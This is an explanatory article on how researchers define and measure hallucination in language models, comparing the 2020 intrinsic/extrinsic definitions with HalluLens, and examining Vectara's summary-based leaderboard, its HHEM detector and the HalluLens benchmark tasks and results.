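# Measuring hallucination in language models: why errors about the world are hard to benchmark and summaries are tested instead

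## What counts as a hallucination, and against which reference

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large collection of text to produce more text, usually in reply to a prompt. Some of what it produces is false or has no basis in anything the model received, and researchers call this hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

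To call an answer a hallucination, an evaluator has to compare it with a reference. For a person's birthday, the reference is a fact about the world. For a summary of a news article, it is the article. The summary is easier to check because the article is short and a reader can compare each statement with it, whereas an answer from memory comes with no such text. Partly for this reason, many evaluators measure how often models make errors in summaries and treat the result as a sign of how truthful the models are in general. Whether this is justified depends partly on the evidence and partly on the definition of hallucination, because the same statement can be a hallucination against one reference but not another.

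Researchers disagree about how to define hallucination. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for papers that define the term and found no consistent use. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, found that definitions differ on what the output has to be wrong about and how confident it has to be. Only 35% of the 91 papers in their audit define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work. An abstention, such as "I don't know", can therefore count against a model in one paper and not in another. What the output has to be wrong about matters more for summaries, because it determines what researchers can test with a summary.

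### The choice of reference

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example about Sherlock Holmes. A prompt includes a statement that Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would probably call this a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, but one who works on general question answering would not, because it is true.

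In their account, anyone who defines hallucination makes three choices, mostly without stating them: a reference world that determines what is true, a rule for how much of that world the model is given, and a conflict policy that determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. For a summary, the reference world is the article, the model is given all of it, and the article takes precedence over any other source.

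A model must answer a closed-book question from memory, with no document or search, and the reference is the real world. If a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and names Haruki Murakami, that is a hallucination because Jon Fosse won. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) falls between these cases. A search step adds documents to the prompt, and the model answers from them. Liu and colleagues let the fetched documents override the model's memory but also include general world knowledge in the reference, so an evaluator of a RAG system has to decide how to judge answers when a document is wrong.

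The scheme is useful for comparing definitions, though it does not fit all of them as neatly as its title suggests. It has three truth values (true, false and unknown), and only a false claim counts as a hallucination. A detail that the article neither states nor denies should therefore be classed as unknown. To count it as an error, the evaluator must also stipulate that the article is a complete account of the events, as Liu and colleagues do in their own example of a summary. Much of the later dispute is about whether that stipulation is reasonable.

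### The 2020 definitions and their spread

"Hallucination" first had a positive meaning in computer vision, where it referred to useful invention, such as filling in the missing part of an image (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*). Machine translation researchers then used the word for translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence.

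The definitions that most later authors start from come from work on summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied systems that compress a BBC news article into one sentence. They count a summary as hallucinated if it contains any stretch of words that the article does not support. Paraphrases are fine, and so is anything a reader can infer from the article. They then divide hallucinations by where the material came from:

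- An intrinsic hallucination takes terms or concepts from the article and misrepresents them. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan. A system wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". All of those words have a basis in the article, but the article does not confirm the combination.
- An extrinsic hallucination brings in material from outside the article. Another system turned Zac Goldsmith into "Nigel Goldsmith", and there is no Nigel in the article.

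Maynez and colleagues allow that a claim with either label may be true. One system added that the election was in 2016, which was correct but not in the article, and they call this a factual hallucination. They report that researchers had no consensus on whether a summary may contain such additions. They themselves considered an addition acceptable if it is true and makes the summary better.

Other researchers quickly adopted this pair of terms. *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (2020) uses them for translation as well as summaries, and gives "this is a book" as an intrinsic hallucination when the source is "this is not a book". The survey by Ji and colleagues then applied the terms to text generation as a whole and changed their definitions. In the survey, intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output is neither supported nor contradicted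 by it. If the source says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019, a summary that gives the date as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the source does not mention, contains an extrinsic one.

This small change in wording reclassifies some hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues count "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic, but it is extrinsic by the survey's wording because nothing in the Goldsmith article rules out that Khan had once been mayor. Many later authors cite both papers, taking their definitions to be the same.

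Ji and colleagues also distinguished faithfulness, which is agreement with a given source whether or not the source is right, from factuality, which is agreement with the facts of the world. They took this distinction from the 2020 paper and noted that other authors had used the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two words mean the same thing. But the two can still mean the same thing in their own survey, because what counts as the source depends on the task. It is the article for a summary, a table of data for a generated match report and the earlier turns for a conversation. For question answering, they observed, the literature mostly treated world knowledge as the source, which makes an ordinary factual error a kind of unfaithfulness.

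*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) divides hallucination into factuality hallucination, which conflicts with real-world facts, and faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the user's instructions or the supplied context.

### HalluLens and the training data

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to this in *HalluLens*. Three of them also co-wrote the 2022 survey. They think factuality is a separate problem because it requires an authority outside the model to say what is true, and people may dispute that authority. In their view, hallucination concerns only what the model had access to, so the only references are the prompt and the training data. They apply the old terms to these two references, calling output inconsistent with the prompt intrinsic hallucination and output inconsistent with the training data extrinsic hallucination.

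The paper's examples show that whether an answer is a hallucination does not depend on whether it is true. In one, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer has been out of date since the 2024 Paris games, but it agrees with the training data, so it is a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination. In another, the prompt includes a document that places the 2024 games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document, so the answer is an intrinsic hallucination. In an example of extrinsic hallucination, a user asks about a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and the model describes its collection of novels.

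The definitions do not make clear whether a detail added to a summary is an intrinsic or an extrinsic hallucination. Intrinsic hallucination includes content that the prompt does not support, as well as content that contradicts it, so an added detail qualifies. But the definition of extrinsic hallucination keeps the 2022 phrase about output that the input can neither support nor refute, which also fits an added detail. The introduction to HalluLens suggests that such details are intrinsic, since it says that intrinsic hallucinations in summaries "either contradict or do not exist in" the source. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) follow this reading in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, where they class a statement that the supplied text does not support as intrinsic, even when it is correct.

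Not everyone has adopted HalluLens's definitions. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey from six months after HalluLens, keeps the definitions of 2022. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) combines the two schemes. It calls output intrinsic if it contradicts the input and extrinsic if it doesn't match the training data, so an addition that matches the training data but isn't supported by the input doesn't clearly fit either category. Kalai and colleagues write that extrinsic hallucinations contradict "the training data or external reality", as if one reference could substitute for the other. In their mathematics it can, because they assume the training data contain no errors, so the data cannot support a false statement. Real training data contain errors and go out of date, so a statement can agree with one reference and contradict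 the other.

*The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024), which appeared before HalluLens, also raises a logical problem with using training data as the reference. If everything that shaped a model's response counts as its input, that input will tend to contradict itself. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so such an input would support every possible output. Bang and colleagues avoid this with a practical rule that a statement is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. The rule is lenient, because the model may give either of two birth dates for the same person if the data contain both.

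### From a definition to a label

Most outputs mix supported and unsupported statements, so evaluators often split a text into atomic claims, which are short statements of one fact each. They then check whether the reference entails each claim, meaning that the claim would have to be true if the reference were true.

van Deemter works through the possibilities with a restaurant that serves Italian food at low prices. "An Italian restaurant" follows from that description, although it leaves out the price. "An affordable veggie Italian restaurant" does not follow, because it adds something. "An affordable Norwegian restaurant" contradicts the description. For a summary only one direction of entailment is a fair demand. The source should entail the summary, but if the summary also had to entail the source, it could leave nothing out. The relation is also less crisp than the logic suggests. If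 the source gives a temperature above 22 degrees, it is hard to say whether "a warm day" follows.

Having people make these judgements is slow and expensive, so most benchmarks use software. A detector is a model trained to label an output as supported or unsupported by a source. AlignScore, a detector that Agnimo and colleagues use for comparison, estimates whether one text supports another. An LLM judge is a general large language model prompted to grade another model's output. Its labels depend on the rule in the prompt, and two quite different rules are in common use.

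Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write them out as formulas:

```
y_faith(a, R) = 1[ ∃c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊭ c ]

y_fact(a, R)  = 1[ ∃c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊨ ¬c  ∨  (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c)) ]
```

Here *a* is the model's answer, claims(*a*) stands for the individual claims in it, and *c* is any one of them. *R* is the reference, in their case a set of short correct answers supplied with the question. The signs ∃, ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "there is at least one", "or", "and" and "not". R ⊨ c means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim, R ⊭ c that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c that it contradicts the claim. A claim is verifiable if it is specific, such as a date, a name or a number, and true(*c*) means that the annotators judged it correct. The **1** before the square bracket equals 1, meaning a hallucination, if the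 condition inside holds and 0 otherwise.

The first rule flags an answer if it contains a claim that the reference doesn't support. The second flags an answer only if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts or a specific claim that is false. The rules differ because a reference R can fail to support a claim c (R ⊭ c) without contradicting it (R ⊨ ¬c). If the question is the capital of France and the reference is "Paris", both rules flag "Lyon" and "Paris, founded in 1887". But if the question is the colour of a clear sky and the reference is "Blue", only the first rule flags an answer that adds that the shade is cerulean.

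The same rules work for summaries if *R* is the source document and *a* is the summary. The first rule then amounts to source-only checking, which counts every claim that the source does not support as an error. Valjakka and colleagues object to labels made with this rule in benchmarks meant to measure factual correctness, but not in the evaluation of summaries, where the evaluator often wants to measure faithfulness.

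### One summary under three schemes

Take an invented source of two sentences:

> The Harbour Street clinic opened in 2012 and has 40 beds. Its director announced on Monday that it will stop taking emergency patients in March.

Suppose the clinic opened in 2011, and the source gives the wrong year but is otherwise correct. Suppose also that the clinic belongs to a charity and has no maternity ward, but the source mentions neither fact. A model writes a summary with four claims.

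| Claim in the summary | Relation to the source | 2020 scheme | HalluLens | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic has 60 beds. | Contradicts it | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | False |
| A charity owns the clinic. | Added | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | True |
| The clinic has a maternity ward. | Added | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | False |
| The clinic opened in 2012. | Copies its mistake | No hallucination | No hallucination | False |

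The claim about the charity is what Maynez and colleagues call a factual hallucination. Under HalluLens, both added claims might also count as extrinsic hallucinations if nothing in the training data supports them, but an evaluator would have to search that data to find out. To identify an intrinsic hallucination, an evaluator needs only the source, which is the main practical appeal of testing summaries.

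Both formulas flag the beds and the maternity ward, but only the first flags the charity. Taken literally, the second also flags the year 2012, which is a specific detail and false. But the annotators who worked for Valjakka and colleagues looked at the reference first and went to outside sources only where the reference did not settle a claim. Here the reference gives the wrong year, so annotators who followed that procedure would accept it. Maynez and colleagues checked the truth only of summaries that already contained a hallucination, so they would not have checked a summary whose only fault was the copied year. A model that corrected the year to 2011 would be scored worse than one that copied the mistake, because the corrected claim, though true, is an intrinsic hallucination under both schemes.

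The example also shows that a percentage alone conveys little. A hallucination rate is the share of outputs that an evaluator counts as hallucinated, so it depends on what the evaluator treats as one output. Under HalluLens, this summary's rate is three in four if each claim is an output, and one in one if the whole summary is. The share of false claims is also three in four, but they are not the same three claims. Checking only against the source counts the claim about the charity and misses the one about the year, while checking against the world counts the year and misses the charity.

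Researchers often describe summaries as a test of intrinsic hallucination. This is correct under the HalluLens definitions, where an error in a summary is intrinsic because it departs from the prompt, whether the model distorted the source or added to it. It is wrong under the 2020 definitions, because summaries test both kinds, and most of the hallucinations that Maynez and colleagues found were extrinsic. Below, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have the HalluLens sense unless the older one is named, and an "unsupported addition" is a claim, true or false, that the source neither states nor contradicts. The older sense is easy to misread when an evaluator reports a low rate of "extrinsic hallucination" on summaries. That rate counts additions to a document the model was given, and measuring it involves no comparison with the training data and no closed-book questions.

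## The case for measuring hallucination with summaries

Vectara sells RAG systems, which businesses run on their own documents. In November 2023 it ranked twelve models by how often their summaries included something the source document did not support, and it released the scoring software. The page with the ranking, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023), also contains a one-paragraph argument for testing models this way. The paragraph was still there, almost word for word, in August 2025, when the ranking covered more than 130 models.

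### The argument

Vectara considered it impossible to determine whether the answer to an arbitrary question is a hallucination, because outsiders don't know precisely what data every model learned from. A program that could do so without a reference source would already have solved the hallucination problem, and would presumably need to be at least as large as the models under test. A summary avoids both difficulties because it can be checked against the source document. Vectara therefore measured errors in summaries and called the result "a good analogue to determine how truthful the models are overall". It also argued that a model in a RAG system in effect summarises search results, so the same figure should indicate how accurate the model will be there.

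The premise about training data holds only if those data are the reference, as they are for extrinsic hallucination in HalluLens. Kalai could tell that DeepSeek-V3 had the birthday wrong without seeing its training data. The point about the judge rules out only a judge with no reference, and an evaluator can give a judge an answer key or let it search the web. The remaining argument is convenience, and in 2023 it was a good one, because Vectara wanted to rerun the test whenever a new model came out and comparing two short texts takes little work.

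Vectara's *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, the blog post that launched the ranking, makes the argument more carefully. It contrasts closed-book answering, where the model relies on its own knowledge, with RAG, where the model only reports what the search returns. A model's summarisation score therefore estimates how accurate a RAG system using it will be "when provided with accurate search results". The paragraph on the leaderboard leaves out that condition. The distinction also counts against the leaderboard's broader claim, because testing how well a model reports what it reads does not obviously measure what it knows.

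### Three substitutions

People who look up a model on a hallucination leaderboard mostly want to know how often it will tell them something untrue. The number they find is the share of summaries to which a program gave a low score. To get from one to the other, they have to accept three substitutions:

- a detector's score for the judgement of a person who has read both texts
- summaries for all work from a supplied text, including answers based on search results
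- work from a supplied text for truthfulness in general, including answers from memory

Vectara supported some of these claims much better than others. It published tests of its detector on two collections of human-labeled summaries, in which the detector did slightly better overall than four rivals. It also admitted that the detector makes mistakes.

Vectara extended its argument from summaries to RAG by describing how RAG works, but gave no measurements. A single coherent article is easier to work from than the text many RAG systems supply, because a search can return passages that disagree or don't contain the answer. Citations are another difference, and Vectara announced a future leaderboard for them on the same page, because models that answer from search results sometimes credit a statement to the wrong source. A model can make this mistake while getting every fact right, and a summary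 of one document would never reveal it.

Vectara called summarization a good analogue for truthfulness in general but gave no further argument for it. One example in the launch post offers some support. Google's PaLM Chat was given a 14-word passage that describes Veeru Devgan as an Indian stunt choreographer and film director. It produced a summary of more than 80 words, adding details of his family and the titles of his films. Vectara checked some of these details with a web search and found that Devgan had not directed *Zakhm* and was Anil Devgan's brother, not his father. These look like errors of memory, which a closed-book question might also have revealed. They appeared in the summary because the model did not keep to the text. A model that habitually fills gaps from memory might well do so in both settings.

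The detector is meant to penalise PaLM Chat just as much if every detail it adds to the passage is correct. A model that knows nothing about Indian cinema but follows the instructions would get a perfect score on the same passage. The launch post has no closed-book results to show whether models that add details when summarising also make up facts when answering from memory.

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the score just as broadly, as a measure of a model's tendency to produce "unsupported or false statements". The detector checks the summary only against the document, so it can identify a statement as false only if the document contradicts it.

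### From prompt to percentage

Vectara set out the current procedure in November 2025, when it replaced the original documents:

1. The model receives an article and a fixed prompt. The prompt asks for a concise summary that uses only the information in the passage, without inference or internal knowledge, and that takes up no more than 20% of the passage's length. A model that cannot summarise the text must reply with a set sentence.
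2. The detector, called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), compares the summary with the article and returns a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the summary is more likely to be consistent with the article.
3. Any summary with a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
4. Vectara then works out two percentages over the whole set of articles:

```
hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 / articles the model summarised

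answer rate        = articles the model summarised / all articles
```

The prompt forbids outside knowledge, so a model that adds a true fact has broken an instruction, and the hallucination rate partly measures how well the model follows instructions. The 2023 prompt was looser but also told the model to stick to the passage. People who ask for a summary of a document often give no such instruction, and a model may behave differently for them.

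Vectara has changed the denominator of its hallucination rate since 2023. In the original test it scored only the documents that every model had summarised, so that no model could gain by refusing the hard ones. This hid a small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which both came out at 3.0%, although GPT-4 Turbo was about 0.3 percentage points worse over all the documents. Now Vectara scores each model on whatever that model answered, and publishes the answer rate so that readers can see which models refuse often. Its chart of the best 25 models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time, but refusals can still lower a model's hallucination rate. For example, a model that would hallucinate on 770 of 7,700 articles, a rate of 10%, might refuse 385 of those 770. Its answer rate would be 95%, which qualifies, and its hallucination rate would fall to 385 out of 7,315, or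 5.3%. Nothing suggests that this happens deliberately, but a reader who compares two hallucination rates should look at the answer rates too.

Vectara scores each summary as a whole, so one wrong name counts the same as a paragraph of invention, and a longer summary has more chances to fail. If each sentence independently had a 1% chance of containing an error, a four-sentence summary would fail 3.9% of the time and a ten-sentence summary 9.6%. In the first table, PaLM Chat had both the longest summaries, at 221 words on average, and the highest failure rate, at 27.2%. Length does not fully explain the differences between models, however. The ordinary PaLM model averaged only 36 words and still failed 12.1% of the time, four times as often as GPT-4, which averaged 81 words.

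The cut-off at 0.5 discards information. Vectara's *HHEM v2*, a 2024 post about the second version of the detector, explains that the detector's scores are calibrated, so 0.8 means an 80% chance that the summary is consistent with its source. If 100 summaries all score 0.9, about ten should contain an inconsistency, but the hallucination rate is zero because none falls below 0.5. If they all score 0.4, the rate is 100%, although only about 60 should contain an inconsistency. The published rate is therefore the share of summaries scored as more likely inconsistent than consistent, which may differ from the share that are inconsistent.

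### How the detector learns

HHEM belongs to a family of detectors that grew out of research on entailment. Researchers in that field had built large collections of text pairs, each labeled for whether the first text supports the second. A model that learns to predict those labels can check summaries, with the document as the first text and the summary as the second. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes several such detectors. SummaC compares individual sentences of the document and the summary and combines the entailment scores. AlignScore learns from several related tasks and works on longer chunks of text. MiniCheck's developers had too few human labels, so they had GPT-4 write examples containing hallucinations.

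Vectara built the first HHEM from a small language model with 184 million parameters, the numbers that training sets. The base model had already been trained on FEVER and VitaminC, two collections of claims paired with evidence. Vectara then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower task) to classify whether a summary is consistent with its document. In the usual method for such a classifier, the model takes a document and a summary together and outputs a number *p* between 0 and 1. If the label is "consistent", the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows quickly as *p* approaches 0. If the label is "inconsistent", the penalty is −log(1 − *p*), which does the reverse. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the total penalty over many pairs.

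With only two labels, a contradiction and an unsupported addition get the same one. Summaries are checked only against the source, so even a true addition counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't support it. Vectara accepts this in *HHEM v2*, calling such an addition "factual but hallucinated".

Such a detector can be small because it only has to check whether the text in front of it names a film's director, which requires no knowledge of the film. It can still get this wrong. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, a post about a later version, includes a passage about the film *Boyhood* that mentions neither a director nor a writer, and a summary that names both. The open version of the first detector gave this summary a score of 0.98, meaning it was almost certainly consistent with the passage. HHEM 2.1 gave it 0.26. The newer detector was also trained on different data. According to Tamber and colleagues,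 several of whom worked at Vectara, the training data for its open version include part of RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which people had marked the hallucinations. The remaining details are confidential.

### The scores since 2023

For the first table, Vectara sent each model 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and every model summarised 831 of them. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo tied for the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.0%, and Anthropic's Claude 2 was at 8.5%. Tamber and colleagues give a median length of about 217 words, and a quarter of the documents had 42 words or fewer. Texts that short leave very little to condense, so a model has to repeat the text or pad it to produce a normal-looking summary, as PaLM Chat did with Devgan. Another quarter of the documents had more than 424 words. The first HHEM could process only 512 tokens at a time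 (a token is a word or part of a word, so 512 tokens are roughly 380 English words), which means it cannot have processed the longest documents in full.

In 2024 Vectara replaced the detector with HHEM 2.1 and recalculated the ranking. The August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* still includes several models from the first table. Their average summary lengths and answer rates match the first table to the decimal place, so Vectara almost certainly rescored the same summaries.

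| Model | Average length (words) | Rate with the first HHEM | Rate with HHEM 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.1 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.1 | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 84.9 | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 82.1 | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 119.9 | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Claude 2 | 87.5 | 8.5% | 17.4% |

Claude 2's hallucination rate went from just under three times GPT-4's to nearly ten times, even though both models' summaries were unchanged. The order of the models hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who uses the leaderboard only to rank them. But the percentages depend on the detector as well as the model, so a rate from 2023 can be compared with one from 2025 only if the same detector produced both.

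By then most good models passed the test, which was another problem. Among the leading models of late 2024, OpenAI's o1 had a hallucination rate of 2.4%, DeepSeek-V3 3.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 6.6%, was an exception. In the table that Vectara published in April 2025, the first 25 models all had rates between 0.7% and 2.2%. They included GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then, which did better than o1. In August the best rate was 0.6%. With 831 documents, that is about five summaries, and a difference of a tenth of a percentage point is about one. The August table also has Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough to run on a phone, at 3.7%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 4.2%, though it would be hard to find anyone who thinks the smaller model is more truthful overall.

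Vectara acknowledged in November 2025 that the top models' scores had become close together, and started again with a new set of 7,731 articles. Some run to 32,000 tokens, and they cover fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology as well as news. Vectara classes roughly half as high-complexity, and gives as an example a page from a video processor's reference manual explaining which pins determine how the device starts up.

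Rates rose, and the models' ranking changed a good deal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, came first at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, all of which can reason at length before they answer, were above 10%. On the old documents gpt-oss-120b had scored 2.4%, slightly better than Flash-Lite's 2.9%, but on the new ones its rate was at least three times Flash-Lite's.

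Vectara attributed the higher rates to harder and longer articles. Its breakdown is consistent with this, since rates were higher for complex texts than for simple ones and generally rose with length. But Vectara also changed the prompt, so the comparison with the old test does not isolate the effect of the articles. The 20% limit may also contribute, because it allows up to 1,000 words for a 5,000-word article but only ten for a 50-word one, and a longer summary can contain more errors. Vectara did not explain why reasoning models did badly. Its result is hard to reconcile with the 2023 claim that summary tests are a good analogue for truthfulness, because Gemini 3 Pro would then be about four times less truthful than Flash-Lite.

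These scores are a year old, and developers have since replaced most of the models. According to the *hallucination-leaderboard* entry in software agency DEV.co's catalogue of open-source projects, the May 2026 version of the leaderboard includes more than 100 models and uses a newer detector, HHEM-2.3.

### Vectara's replies, and its interest in the result

One objection Vectara anticipated on the original page was that it used a model to evaluate models. It replied that a large round of human annotation would be out of date as soon as it appeared, whereas a program can score each new model on release and other people can run it too. It also argued that detecting hallucinations is much easier than building a model that has none, and that a detector is good enough if its judgements correlate highly with those of human raters. Checking a text against a document does take less knowledge than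 writing a reliable one from memory, but the argument also depends on the correlation holding for the models now in the table, not only for the older systems whose summaries make up much of the labelled data.

In *HHEM 2.1*, Vectara also argued against the obvious alternative, an LLM judge. Such judges are slow and expensive, and a model that grades the output of a similar model may create what Vectara calls an "echo chamber". They can also change without notice. When Vectara gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the prompt template from RAGTruth, precision (the share of flagged summaries that contain a hallucination) and recall (the share of hallucinated summaries that the judge flags) nearly swapped values compared with RAGTruth's results. Vectara suspected that OpenAI had updated the models in between. Tamber and colleagues nevertheless later proposed an LLM judge, which sees human annotations of other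 summaries of the same article before judging a new one.

Another objection was that a program that only copies sentences from the document would score perfectly. "Absolutely", Vectara answered, explaining that it was measuring consistency and regarded the quality of summaries as a separate task. That is a fair defence of a consistency test, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim about truthfulness overall, because a program that only copies has no knowledge of the world. The new length limit stops a model from copying a whole article, though not from copying a fifth of it.

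Vectara also has a commercial interest in how people measure hallucination. It sells access to HHEM and to a product that corrects the hallucinations HHEM finds, and it recommended both at the end of the post that introduced the new leaderboard. It has entered its own language model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which came fourth in April 2025 with a rate of 0.9%, as measured by Vectara's detector on documents Vectara chose. This doesn't mean the scores are wrong, and a company whose customers rely on RAG has good reason to want an accurate detector.

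It does make outside checks more important, but they have become harder. In 2023 Vectara published the detector, the documents and all the summaries, and cited repeatability as a reason for using a model as the judge. The current detector is a commercial product, and Vectara keeps the new articles private so that developers cannot tune their models to them. Outsiders can still download HHEM-2.1-Open, a free version of an earlier detector, and run it on their own documents, but they cannot reproduce the ranking.

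## The case for checking answers against the training data

Vectara tested summaries because outsiders cannot see a model's training data. Bang and colleagues think the training data is still the right reference for a model's answers from memory, and they designed three of the tests in HalluLens to approximate it.

### Why separate hallucination from factuality

By Bang and colleagues' definition, the model that names Tokyo as the latest Olympic host is out of date but isn't hallucinating. They insist on this distinction partly because the two faults need different repairs. Training a model to decline when it is uncertain can reduce hallucination, but it doesn't add any facts. Connecting the model to a search engine improves factuality by supplying newer facts. A benchmark about current events partly measures how recent a model's training data are, since data that end in 2023 can't cover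 what happened in 2024. Bang and colleagues therefore reject FreshQA and RealTimeQA, two such benchmarks, as tests of hallucination.

The distinction could also help a developer find the cause of an error. If the right answer was in the training data, the model failed to learn or recall it. If the answer was never there, the model should have declined to answer. A score that only compares answers with the world treats the two cases alike. In the version of HalluLens published at the ACL conference, Bang and colleagues therefore require that a test of extrinsic hallucination use questions whose answers lie within the training data, and that its scoring distinguish a refusal from a false answer.

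The first condition is the hard one. In a blog post, *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs*, Weng (2024) also defined extrinsic hallucination by the pre-training data, the huge text collection used in the first stage of training. But she wrote that the collection is so large that finding the relevant passages and checking for conflicts is too much work to do for every output. She therefore treated the data as a proxy for world knowledge and asked whether an output is factual and outside sources can verify it. This is practical, but it loses the distinction between contradicting the training data and being wrong about the world, so Tokyo counts as a hallucination again.

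HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a smaller substitute for the training data. Bang and colleagues assume that most advanced models were trained on Wikipedia, so they take their questions from it and check the answers against it instead of searching the web.

### Short questions

The first task, PreciseWikiQA, has 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. A program generates new questions for each evaluation, so developers cannot train a model on the test. It sorts 44,754 Wikipedia pages that editors have marked as good into ten levels of difficulty by harmonic centrality. A page has high centrality if many other pages lead to it in a few clicks, and Bang and colleagues use centrality as a rough guide to how often the page's content appears in training data. The program draws 500 pages from each level and picks one section of each page at random. Llama-3.1-70B,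 a model from Meta, writes a question about the section and then, in a separate step, answers it from the text. The program discards answers of more than ten words.

The same Llama model then grades the answers of the models under test. It first decides whether a model refused, and if not, whether the answer is correct, incorrect or unverifiable. The last two both count as hallucinations. Three rates follow:

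```
false refusal rate  = refusals / all questions

hallucination rate  = wrong answers / questions the model answered

correct answer rate = correct answers / all questions
```

Human annotators checked 250 of the generated answers against the source text and found 97.2% correct. The grader was right about refusals 96.7% of the time and about correctness 95.6% of the time. Errors of this size hardly matter when models' hallucination rates range from 27% to 85%, but they make a gap of one or two percentage points meaningless. A minor concern is that Llama-3.1-70B is also one of the 13 models tested.

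### Long answers

LongWiki's prompts require answers of at least a paragraph, for example on the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. All 250 come from the five easier levels, because models would refuse too many of the harder ones. A larger Llama model, Llama-3.1-405B, splits each answer into atomic claims. The program finds Wikipedia pages that match names in the prompt, cuts them into passages and selects the five closest to each claim. The Llama model then checks whether those passages support the claim.

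Precision is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. A model could get perfect precision by making one safe claim and stopping, so the task also measures recall against a target of 32 supported claims, and combines the two:

```
precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

recall@32 = supported claims / 32     (at most 1)

F1@32     = 2 × precision × recall@32 / (precision + recall@32)
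```

An answer with 40 claims, 24 of them supported, has a precision of 60%, a recall of 75% and an F1 of 67%. An answer with a single supported claim has perfect precision but an F1 of only 6%.

This checker is much weaker than the one for short questions. Annotators reviewed 500 claims and agreed with its verdict on 76.8%. In 15.4% of cases, the search missed relevant evidence in Wikipedia. Sometimes the verdict was still right, as with the claim that human hair is made of keratin, and Bang and colleagues suspect that the Llama model was drawing on its own memory. Five percent of the claims could not be verified anywhere in Wikipedia. HalluLens counts unverifiable claims as hallucinations, even though the models learned from much more than Wikipedia.

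### Invented names

The third task, NonExistentRefusal, uses questions about things that don't exist. For one part, a program swaps parts of real names to make 8,000 new names for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", and checks that none is in a reference database. For the other part, language models make up 1,950 businesses, events and products. Two models propose names and a third combines them, because models often recognise their own inventions. A web search confirms that nothing has the resulting names.

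The score is the false acceptance rate, the share of replies that treat the invented thing as real. A Llama model grades the replies, and it agreed with human judgements on 94.8% of a sample of 440. This task largely avoids the problem of closed training data, because researchers can be fairly sure, without seeing the data, that a model learned nothing about an invented animal.

### Results for the models of 2024, and newer runs

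The table gives scores for six of the 13 models. The share of wrong answers among all short questions follows from the two columns before it.

| Model | Short questions refused | Wrong, of those answered | Wrong, of all short questions | Long-answer claims supported | Invented names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.2% | 45.4% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 11.6% | 56.9% | 6.9% |
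| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 40.1% | 52.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 24.4% | 57.0% | 36.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.1% | 75.5% | 74.7% | 38.1% | 83.5% |
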